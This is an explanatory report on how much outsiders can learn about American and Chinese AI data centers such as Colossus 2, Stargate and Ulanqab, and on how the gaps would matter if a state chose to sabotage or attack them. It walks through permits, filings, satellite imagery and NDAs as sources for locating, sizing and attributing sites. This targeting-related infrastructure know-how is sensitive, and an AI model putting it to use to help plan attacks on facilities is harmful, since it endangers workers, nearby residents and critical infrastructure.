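# How visible are American and Chinese AI data center sites, and what does the difference mean for targeting?

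## What must a rival know about an AI data center before it can target it?

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. The largest known ones are in the United States, and China is building its own. Both governments treat AI as a national security matter, so each has reason to watch the other's sites, and strategists have written about whether states might attack them. Outsiders can learn much more about some sites than others.

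Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains a public database of AI data centers. Its page *Colossus 2*, on a site in Memphis, Tennessee, lists the owner of the chips as SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. It lists the users as SpaceXAI, the AI developer Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor. As of August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had computing capacity equivalent to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment.

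The second page, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, covers a campus in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. As of October 2026, it also has a capacity estimate, equal to 123,000 H100 chips and 221 MW. VNET is known to run the campus. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as both owner and user of the chips, but marks both entries "speculative". An outsider can locate, size and date both campuses, but cannot confirm whose chips and models are inside the one at Ulanqab.

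### What these sites are, and two ways to measure them

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart, that run hardware specialized for AI and share a hardware owner or an operator. Frontier AI data centers are the largest of these sites, able to train or run the most capable models. The category has no sharp lower limit, but *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives Epoch AI's threshold for tracking a site as roughly 100 MW at full buildout, with a lower threshold outside the United States.

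The size results from how companies train large models. Training takes thousands of chips joined by very fast links, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), while a few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips can answer users' requests efficiently. Developers therefore put chips close together, and they have built larger clusters for each generation of models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems built since 2019, found that the power needs of AI supercomputers doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025 was the first Colossus, also in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW, as much power as 250,000 households use. Epoch AI's overview of 99 sites now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, though the site's own page gives a much lower figure. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

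IT power is the electric power available to a site's servers, network and storage. It excludes cooling and other overhead, which typically add 20 to 50 percent. It measures capacity, and sites on average consume only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a site's H100e by dividing its chips' combined peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, by the peak rate of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The August estimate of Colossus 2's peak rate was 2.20 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 1.11 million H100e. H100e is based on peak rates, so it doesn't measure how busy the chips are.

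A site's computing capacity is not always proportional to its power. According to the figures on the site pages, Colossus 2 in Memphis has a little over four times the IT power of the Ulanqab campus but nine times its computing capacity. That is nearly 1,200 H100e per megawatt at Colossus 2 and about 560 at Ulanqab, where the researchers think the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. Anyone who infers computing capacity from power alone has to guess the chip type, which is only an estimate at both sites.

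### Six things an outsider may or may not know

Knowledge about a data center comes in separate pieces, and having one does not guarantee having the next:

1. Does the site exist?
2. Where is it?
3. How large is it, in computing capacity and in power?
4. Is it operating, or still under construction?
5. Who owns the chips, and who uses them?
6. What work do the chips do: training new models, serving existing ones, or something else?

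Epoch AI's database has less information on the later items in this list. In a version with 96 sites, it gives a country and a power estimate for every site, a street address for 82, a chip owner for 86 and users for only 71. It labels some of those owners and users "speculative", and it has no field for the kind of work a site does. The complete coverage of country and power somewhat overstates how well the method works, because a site enters the database only after somebody has found it. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its sites held 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. At its launch, the database covered 13 American sites and about 15 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

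An AI data center's existence, location, size and operation are hard to hide because its chips turn electricity into heat, and at this scale the cooling equipment usually has to stand outdoors. Construction is also visible and takes a year or more. At Ulanqab, satellite images showed land being cleared in March 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the first building was operational in July 2025 and that four were operational by December, allowing three months for fitting out a building after its structure was complete.

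Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can still mostly detect facilities of about 10,000 H100e, mainly by satellite, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They note that this figure rests on a single open analysis, so it is a rough guide. The Ulanqab campus is about twelve times that size.

Satellite images alone seldom reveal where an AI data center is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cautions that even a very large data center may look too generic to identify for someone who does not already know its location. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, found a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi by searching images of one county after a newspaper had named the county. Researchers also disagree about how well images show a data center's computing capacity. Lennart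 Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are difficult to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellites cannot see through roofs, but holds that broad estimates of capacity are still possible.

Attribution means establishing which company owns the chips at a site and which company uses them. Neither has to be the company that owns the building. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Such arrangements are common. Some of the largest developers get most of their computing capacity from other companies' clouds, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a list of the buildings they own would miss much of the capacity they use.

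A data center's tenant can also change without any change to the building, so satellite images would not show it. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the capacity of that older Memphis site, whose chips still belong to SpaceXAI. Cleanview, a data center tracker, reports that SpaceX described Anthropic's agreements for the Memphis sites in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. The public knows about the agreements partly because of that filing. Without such a disclosure, the arrangement at a site is often secret, in America as elsewhere.

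Knowing who bought the chips is of limited help to a rival, because sales data can show that a company has many chips without showing where it keeps them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures in which researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company, but had identified sites housing only 15 percent of the total.

Attribution can also fail in the United States. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, on a site in Nebraska, lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", with the same "speculative" label as at Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a campus in Inner Mongolia, names Huawei as the chip owner without that qualifier, though it lists no user. The opening pair illustrates a real tendency, but both countries have exceptions.

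The work the chips do is the hardest of the six to learn from outside. Operators can use the same building to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and Epoch AI points out that they can also run many jobs in parallel or divide a site among several users. Colossus 2 has three users, so it may have no single workload. Companies sometimes disclose what a site is used for. VNET has described the Ulanqab campus as oriented to large language models and as handling training-related requests, which is more than Epoch AI reports about the workload in Memphis. But VNET is describing a campus it wants to fill, and it doesn't say what runs there on any given day.

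Checking such a statement requires some access to the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists many signs that might distinguish training from serving, such as power draw and the traffic between chips. Nearly all of them require sensors or inspectors inside the facility. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could usually tell the two apart in simulations with a single power meter for the whole facility, but someone would still have to install the meter.

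### Why a government might want to know

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, gives the best-known reason a state might target a rival's AI data centers. They argued that no major power would let a rival race towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of such a system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and expecting this would deter states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believed that it already described the position of the AI superpowers. In their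 account, states would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then open sabotage, and finally physical attacks on data centers, which they thought likely unnecessary. They also wanted states to distinguish destabilizing projects from everyday AI services, through inspections if necessary, so that a conflict would spare the everyday services.

This reasoning is much disputed, but it shows which knowledge would matter. MAIM is aimed at projects, and identifying a project requires knowing who uses the chips and for what. A government that followed the theory as written would need reliable answers to all six questions, but especially to those two, which outsiders most often cannot answer. A government with a cruder aim, such as reducing a rival's total computing capacity in a war, would need to know only whether a site exists, where it is, how big it is and whether it is operating. So poor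 attribution does not by itself protect a site. It may only leave an attacker less sure whether the site it hit was being used to develop superintelligence or to run a consumer chatbot.

### What the public knows and what a state knows

Everything so far concerns open-source intelligence, which draws on material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as filings, news reports and commercial satellite images. Governments also have their own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing, which arms control treaties call "national technical means". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, traces the term from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification, to New START in 2010. States can also recruit people inside a company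 or break into its networks.

The nuclear record suggests that these additions matter a lot. Intelligence from member states has helped the International Atomic Energy Agency with undeclared enrichment in Iran and undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that intelligence agencies will search for secret data centers in much the same way, by investigating front companies and watching industrial buildings that an owner could convert. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the most promising approach as combining satellite images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites, which private researchers cannot demand.

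Public sources don't show how far all this closes the gap for AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers an outside estimate and expresses only the hope that the American government secretly maintains a credible one.

The word "speculative" on the Ulanqab page therefore describes only what Epoch AI could establish from open sources. American intelligence may or may not know the tenant's name. Open sources set the minimum that any government can know, because any government can read the same filings and buy the same images at little cost and almost no risk. A Chinese analyst can already learn the names of the Memphis site's users from these sources, but an American analyst would have to get, or at least confirm, the names of Ulanqab's users by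 other means.

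## How do American AI data center sites become public?

The United States has no system designed to disclose AI data centers, but choosing and approving a site involves county offices, state regulators and utilities. They publish records for other purposes, such as proving who owns a parcel of land or letting neighbors object to pollution. Someone who collects these records can usually learn where a site is, roughly how large it will be and when it should open. Information about the chip owner and the users more often comes from the companies themselves.

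### What governments publish before a site opens

A developer begins by buying or leasing land. County offices record deeds, so anyone can look up the parcel, its size and the legal name of the buyer, which is often a shell company. If the zoning does not permit a data center, the developer has to ask the city or county to change it. State laws generally require the local government to announce the request and hold a public hearing before it votes. The hearing documents reveal the project and its location, and a site plan may also show how many buildings the developer wants.

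Many developers also ask for a tax abatement, an agreement in which a local government gives up part of its property tax for some years. Elected officials vote on it in public. In Texas, they must give 30 days' notice and name the applicant, the location, the type of construction and its estimated cost. The agreement sets out what the company promises to build. Epoch AI cites the agreement for the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center as an example of a useful legal document. These documents also state the project's cost, which is a poor guide to computing capacity because the figure may or may not include the chips.

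The air permit, a license to operate equipment that pollutes the air, usually contains more than either of these. A data center normally needs one even if it takes all its electricity from the grid, because it keeps diesel generators for power cuts. The generators may run only in tests and emergencies, but the Clean Air Act and the state rules under it regulate equipment by what it could emit in a year, and regulators commonly assume 500 hours of operation for an emergency generator. On that assumption, a data center with a hundred large generators could emit hundreds of tons of nitrogen oxides, enough to require approval before construction starts, whereas a hospital with a single generator would emit little.

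To calculate those tons, the regulator has to know how many engines there are and how powerful each one is, so the permit also discloses the site's backup capacity. For example, a site with 100 generators of 3 MW each has 300 MW of backup power. Operators often size their backup to carry the whole site at its peak, so 300 MW is a reasonable first estimate of the site's peak power. Epoch AI cautions that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Gas turbines also need an air permit, whether they supply main or backup power.

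Permit applications often also give the address, the number of planned buildings and the owner of the facility, who is not necessarily the owner of the chips. Companies can claim trade secrecy for some of what they submit, but the Clean Air Act does not let them do so for emissions data. For larger sources of pollution, the regulator must publish a draft permit and invite comments. Many local and state governments put the documents online, but Epoch AI finds nothing for some sites.

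A permit describes a plan, which may change. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 gigawatt (GW) of total facility power in February 2026, noting that xAI itself projected a build of only 12 months. Epoch AI later estimated that the site had only 490 MW of IT power in early April and almost twice that in June. Construction was still very fast, but anyone relying on the forecast would have overestimated the site's size for several months.

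Under the Clean Water Act, a builder who disturbs an acre or more of land needs a stormwater permit. The city or county also issues building permits, which typically give an address and a floor area. Some permit documents describe the cooling system. One for Google's Omaha site lists a cooling capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 210 MW using standard industry conversion factors. Final inspections and occupancy certificates show when a company may start using a building, but not whether it has installed any chips.

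Connecting a data center to the grid creates public records because a utility can seldom supply hundreds of megawatts without new lines or power plants, and state commissions examine many of those investments in public proceedings. Publicly owned utilities also vote on large customers in open meetings. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies Memphis, approved 150 MW for the first Colossus in November 2024. Epoch AI has also used an update from the Memphis city utility about power requests for Colossus 2, and notices of new demand from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest. These records help establish a site's size and timing but often omit the customer's name.

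### What companies and outsiders add

Companies don't have to announce their data center sites publicly, but when they do, the tenant is often named for the first time. Suppliers also disclose details about the sites. Crusoe, which built the Stargate site in Abilene, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report, and the construction firm Mortenson has discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana.

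A company preparing a share sale has to disclose more, and under stricter rules, in its S-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission puts online. The figures deserve more trust than those in a press release because the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for false statements in the document. The company must disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important, including its main properties, large contracts and risks, but it does not have to list its data centers. A site that makes up much of a company's business will probably appear, but Google or Microsoft can leave out a site worth billions of dollars because it is a small part of their business. Accounting rules also require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

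Journalists and residents find some of the missing information. They request regulators' emails under state public records laws and photograph sites from aircraft and drones. Thermal cameras are particularly useful because running equipment gives off heat, so the images help show whether a site is operating. Opponents also go to court, where both sides put more facts on record.

### Colossus: turbines before permits

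In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city. In September, Elon Musk posted on X that the first cluster of 100,000 H100 chips was running after 122 days of work. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed after SpaceX acquired xAI, repeats both figures and adds that the building had been a factory.

xAI built the site faster than the grid could supply power or regulators could issue permits. It brought in portable gas turbines, and the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held that such turbines could run for 364 days without one. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. The mayor of Memphis responded that only 15 were running. The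 group then published thermal images showing 33 giving off heat. On July 2, 2025, the department issued a permit for 15.

xAI had meanwhile started on Colossus 2. Satellite images collected by Epoch AI show land clearing next to an existing building in Memphis at the end of February 2025. By September, gas turbines for the site stood in Southaven, just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that xAI chose Mississippi possibly to get faster approval. Mississippi's regulator had determined that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

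The exemption also eliminated the document where the public would have learned the number of turbines. According to Gaffney, black fabric covers the roadside fence around the Southaven plant, although residents can hear the plant from inside their homes. In February 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) presented drone and thermal images of the turbines and concluded that xAI was still defying federal rules. The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) used regulators' emails to count 59 turbines. By the end of the month, the count was 69. SpaceXAI then agreed with the Mississippi regulator to remove them all, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). The company estimated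 that this would take a year, according to *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell, 2026).

The turbine count is better evidence of the most power the data center could use than of how much it uses. Gaffney puts the plant's capacity in July at about 1,775 MW, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of the IT power at Colossus 2. Cooling and other overhead account for part of the difference, and a company may also install generators as spares or ahead of its next building.

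In the lawsuit, the American government disclosed the national security value of a model trained at an identified site, information that no permit contains. In June 2026 the Department of Justice moved to intervene on the company's side, arguing that shutting down the power supply of Colossus 2 would threaten national security. In a supporting sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Grok, SpaceXAI's model, was one of only four proprietary frontier models then able to support national security work. A foreign government could already have suspected that Grok mattered to the Pentagon, which had announced a contract with xAI the year before, but the declaration confirmed it under oath.

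Musk's posts are another source on what the data centers contain. In July 2025 he wrote that Colossus 1 had 230,000 chips, all training Grok, and that a first batch of 550,000 newer chips would start going online at Colossus 2 within weeks. Epoch AI dates the first cluster at Colossus 2, of about 110,000 chips, to October 2025. In its June 2026 filing, SpaceX lists a second cluster of 110,000 and says it expects to add at least 220,000 more in the next phase. Musk's posts have therefore been fairly accurate about what xAI had already built, but have predicted expansions well before they happened.

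The filing contains answers to most of the six questions. In it, SpaceX says Colossus 2 is in Memphis and gives chip types, chip numbers, megawatts and construction times for individual clusters. The first cluster at Colossus 2 was 210 MW and took 91 days to build, and the second was 220 MW and took 64 days. SpaceX gives a total of about 1.0 GW for the two Colossus sites. Epoch AI has used the cluster figures to check its own estimates from images. SpaceX also stated that Colossus 2 was training its next models, including Grok-5, which helps with the hardest of the six questions. That statement soon covered only part of the site's work, since Anthropic was due to begin using Colossus 2 that month.

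According to a passage that a commenter quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*, the filing also prices Anthropic's agreements for the two sites at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. An earlier draft put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, but SpaceX removed that figure before publication, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX left in the chip counts and the megawatts, which would interest a foreign intelligence service more, so it seems to have been thinking about competitors and customers.

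Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on October 26 and confirms the company's relationship with SpaceX. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic also described a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and partners house them in dedicated facilities. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the first such facility opened in 2026, that the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, and that some planned facilities will burn natural gas on site. These details don't give the location of any building, but a researcher can use them to work out whose permits to look for, and in which states. When Anthropic announced its first sites with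 Fluidstack, it included Texas and New York among the locations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025).

Even when two companies have named each other, readers may still have to match their disclosures. For the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX reported that a "Customer B" had provided 34.5 percent of its revenue, about $5.0 billion. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term computing capacity in the same quarter without naming the provider. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) sets the two figures side by side but relies on a press report, not the filings, to identify Customer B as Anthropic.

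### Stargate: a tenant first, then the sites

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend $500 billion on American AI data centers over four years. OpenAI said that the first construction was in Texas and that the partners were looking at sites elsewhere. The public therefore knew Stargate's tenant before it knew most of the locations. Local records usually show a site first and the tenant later or never.

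In September 2025 the partners named sites in Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and Lordstown in Ohio. They also announced a site in the Midwest, which they identified in October as Port Washington, Wisconsin, when they added Saline Township in Michigan. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed all seven sites in April 2026. The table gives each site's planned total power, including cooling, and the power that schedules at the time implied for late 2026.

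| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned power | Position in April 2026 | Due by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | About four of eight buildings operating, 0.6 GW | All eight buildings |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Roofing the first of 10 buildings | Handover of the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Foundations | Still under construction |
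| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Frame and roof of the first building | Delivery of the first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundations | Still under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundations | Still under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land | Unknown |

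OpenAI is the intended user of all seven sites. Five were projected to be finished in the last quarter of 2028, so Abilene is probably still the only one with much computing capacity in December 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* described one of the five as still under construction and projected that it would have 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028.

The figures in the table are not fully comparable because some companies report IT power and others report total power, often without specifying which. For example, Vantage reported 1.4 GW of IT power for Shackelford County, which Epoch AI converted to about 2 GW of total power by allowing for the cooling needed in a Texas summer.

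Abilene has the most extensive public record, but no single document in it would have been enough to establish the site's size. In early 2025 Crusoe sought an air permit from the Texas environmental regulator for gas turbines of about 360 MW. The campus also draws power from the grid, so treating that figure as its total power would underestimate it by a factor of three. Crusoe voluntarily disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or 400,000 across the eight buildings, equivalent to about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI has six separate sources on the site's power, including some of its own estimates based on cooling equipment.

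Abilene also shows how quickly an announcement about a site's tenant can go out of date. OpenAI had planned to expand to 2.1 GW there, then moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft joined Crusoe for an adjacent 900 MW site. OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans are both public, but a foreign analyst working from the earlier announcement would still have attributed the neighboring buildings to OpenAI.

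OpenAI has kept announcing sites since the April survey. In July 2026 it chose Effingham County, Georgia, for a project with 3.2 GW under contract from Georgia Power. ServerNews' *OpenAI намерена построить 3,2-ГВт ИИ ЦОД Project Camelia в Джорджии* (2026) soon reported the details in Russian, including the name of the industrial park. In August OpenAI leased a campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, put its capacity at 10 GW. On the same day Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reported 8 GW for what appears to be the same campus, with a first phase of 4.25 GW. Totals like these describe the finished site, which may be years away, and Epoch AI notes that companies do not always explain the stages in between.

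### Why companies publicize their sites

Companies published much of this information without being required to, in good part for financial reasons. SpaceX told investors in its filing that it had brought a cluster online in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center, and called speed a competitive advantage. Chip counts and megawatts helped support that claim. SpaceX later raised $75 billion in its share sale.

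Lenders care specifically about the tenant. According to Global Data Center Hub, a developer takes the signed lease to a bank and borrows against the tenant's promise to pay. A well-known tenant makes the loan easier to get, so the developer gains from naming it. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. In August 2026, Macquarie announced an investment platform to build data centers with Anthropic as the anchor tenant, before the partners had identified the sites.

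Customers and prospective employees are also part of the audience. Anthropic wrote in its filing that customers consistently want more computing capacity than it has, which gives it reason to show that more is coming. The evidence about recruitment is weaker, but when Mark Zuckerberg publicized Meta's largest planned data centers in July 2025, he promised the company's AI researchers more computing capacity per person than anyone else could offer.

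Companies also publicize their sites for political reasons. Stargate's sponsors announced it beside the president, and Macquarie's statement about Anthropic's future sites promises construction jobs and says Anthropic will cover increases in consumers' electricity prices. Such promises are meant for the places that have to approve data centers, and many of those places are turning against data centers. Lordstown has banned further ones. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* mentions a new moratorium on approvals in Texas. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that voters across the country overwhelmingly rejected data center projects and initiatives on November 3, 2026.

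Companies have responded to this in different ways. Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven in the week before the vote. OpenAI has considered a friendlier name for data centers, "compute campuses" (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*). But an early announcement gives opponents time to organize before the zoning hearing, so a developer that expects a hostile vote has good reason to keep its tenant's name, and even the project's purpose, secret for as long as the law allows.

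## What do American developers keep hidden?

American developers are most secretive while choosing a site. They commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) covering what the company tells them. The project usually stops being secret around the time construction starts, because the approvals are public, but the identity of the chips' users can stay secret much longer.

### Agreements, code names and shell companies

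A developer typically contacts a town's economic development office while still comparing several places. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reports that developers at that stage want to protect the identities of possible tenants, their financing plans and their engineering plans. Officials who have signed a nondisclosure agreement can negotiate over land, water, power and tax breaks, but they cannot tell residents about the talks. Residents may first hear of the project when it comes up for a public vote, after officials have settled most of the terms.

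Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes one such project in Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people. In December 2024, Applied Digital, a Dallas developer, signed NDAs with members of the state's economic development agency, and in January 2026 it signed NDAs with the board that negotiated the deal. At least five state senators and the parish assessor signed too. Residents heard rumors in late 2025, but when they asked, officials said nothing or told them the details were confidential. The board approved the deal with little discussion at a public meeting in April 2026, and the state announced it in May. Officials had kept a large data center, whose first phase will draw 300 MW, secret for almost a year and a half.

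The Boyce agreements used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Code names let officials put a project on an agenda or discuss it by email without naming the company, so a search for "Applied Digital" will miss those records.

Developers use shell companies to keep their names out of documents that have to be public. A developer forms a new company, often in a state that does not publish owners' names, and the new company buys the land and applies for the permits. The records may then give the correct location and size under a name that nobody recognizes. Quartz (2026) reports that a firm called Willowbend Capital submitted permit applications for Google while Google's name stayed out of public filings. Shell companies work less well against someone who studies many sites. Epoch AI confirmed that the buildings it had found in Mississippi were Amazon's by comparing them with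 an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana.

The available counts suggest that NDAs are normal but not universal. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found them in 25 of 31 Virginia localities that had an existing, approved or proposed data center, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*, though Michigan Public describes the 31 as projects. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that NDAs covered four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials knew about projects more than a year before the public did. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. For most of the proposals, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies.

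Some local governments don't sign nondisclosure agreements with developers. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, negotiated a $10 billion data center without one and posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements, and the signed deal on its website.

These counts mostly predate policy changes at some of the largest builders. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October, and OpenAI in the week of the November elections. OpenAI also promised to publish its data centers' water and power use, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. If it publishes figures for each site, outsiders will learn how much power each one actually uses.

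But the pledges don't always bind partners and contractors. Saxena points to an OpenAI project in Wisconsin where partners had signed two confidentiality agreements with a state agency. The gap is especially large for OpenAI because Oracle and other partners build and own much of the infrastructure it uses, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI调整数据中心选址政策* (2026) reported to Chinese readers the day after the announcement.

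### Public-records laws and their exemptions

An NDA does not normally override a state's public-records law, which lets anyone request documents that a government holds. In Hermantown, Minnesota, an NDA prevented the city from sharing information about a 1.8-million-square-foot data center that Google had proposed. The information came out through a records request, according to the Minnesota House. But residents have to suspect that a project exists before they can ask about it, and even then the law may exempt the documents they want from disclosure.

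The usual exemption is for trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The company marks parts of its documents as confidential, and the agency decides whether to accept the claim. In 2025 the developer Fundamental Data obtained a West Virginia air permit for a gas plant meant to power a data center. It had blacked out large parts of the application, and the state regulator accepted most of the redactions on grounds of business confidentiality. An air permit is usually one of the best sources on a site's size, but redactions like these make it less useful.

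West Virginia has since gone further. A 2025 law exempts from the state's Freedom of Information Act any information that a "high impact" data center gives the state's commerce department and identifies as confidential business information, according to the West Virginia Legislature. The developer's letter to the department must include the location, acreage, cost, completion date and power needs, according to the West Virginia Press Association. The exemption can cover nearly everything an outsider would want to know about the building before construction starts. Tony (2026) reports in *WV leaders double down on hiding project information* that a panel of state lawmakers advanced a rule in February that would keep basic project information confidential.

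Most recent bills on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) would restrict them, but few have passed. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) counted four states with active bills against NDAs in July and nine where similar bills had failed or stalled. Ohio's bill would void the agreements and, like Michigan's, impose fines of up to $1,000. Pennsylvania's would attach an NDA ban to a sales tax exemption. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro banned NDAs on data center projects at the Pennsylvania agencies he oversees.

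By late August, only Delaware's bill had cleared a legislature, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). It passed its final vote 37 to 3 and went to the governor. The bill would prohibit state and local agencies from signing NDAs that withhold information from the public about data centers of 100 MW or more, which includes any frontier AI data center.

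Business groups have been the main opponents. In Minnesota, a bipartisan bill stalled in committee after these groups lobbied against it, KAXE (2026) reports. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argues that NDAs make companies more forthcoming with officials and bring more people into the talks. That may be true, but the people who join the talks still can't tell anyone else what they learn.

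Florida lawmakers considered both expanding and limiting data center secrecy in the same session. An early version of the state's data center bill banned NDAs. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Florida lawmakers’ data center bills move ahead amid DeSantis concerns* that the Senate later proposed having agencies disclose a planned data center but keep the company's name confidential for 12 months. The final law, the Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), does not ban NDAs. It lets a developer keep its siting plans confidential at an economic development agency for 12 months, but without the 12-month extension that other businesses can request. A companion bill that would have added an exemption for plans held by cities and counties died in March.

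All of these measures deal mainly with business confidentiality. Security exemptions exist, but they are more general. Florida, for example, exempts information about critical infrastructure. A 2002 federal law also lets companies give the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure without exposing it to federal or state records requests. That law protects only what a company submits under it, so a site's zoning file and air permit remain public.

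### Why the tenant is the best-kept secret

Banning NDAs would not necessarily reveal which AI developer uses a data center, because local officials may not know. When they speak of a project's "end user", they usually mean the company that will occupy the building, such as Google or Meta. An AI developer that rents computing capacity there from a cloud company does not buy land or install generators, so its name need not appear in a deed or permit.

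Both parties to that contract have reasons to keep it private. The cloud company may be negotiating with the tenant's competitors and does not want them to know what it agreed to. The tenant does not want rivals to know how much capacity it will have for its next model, or when.

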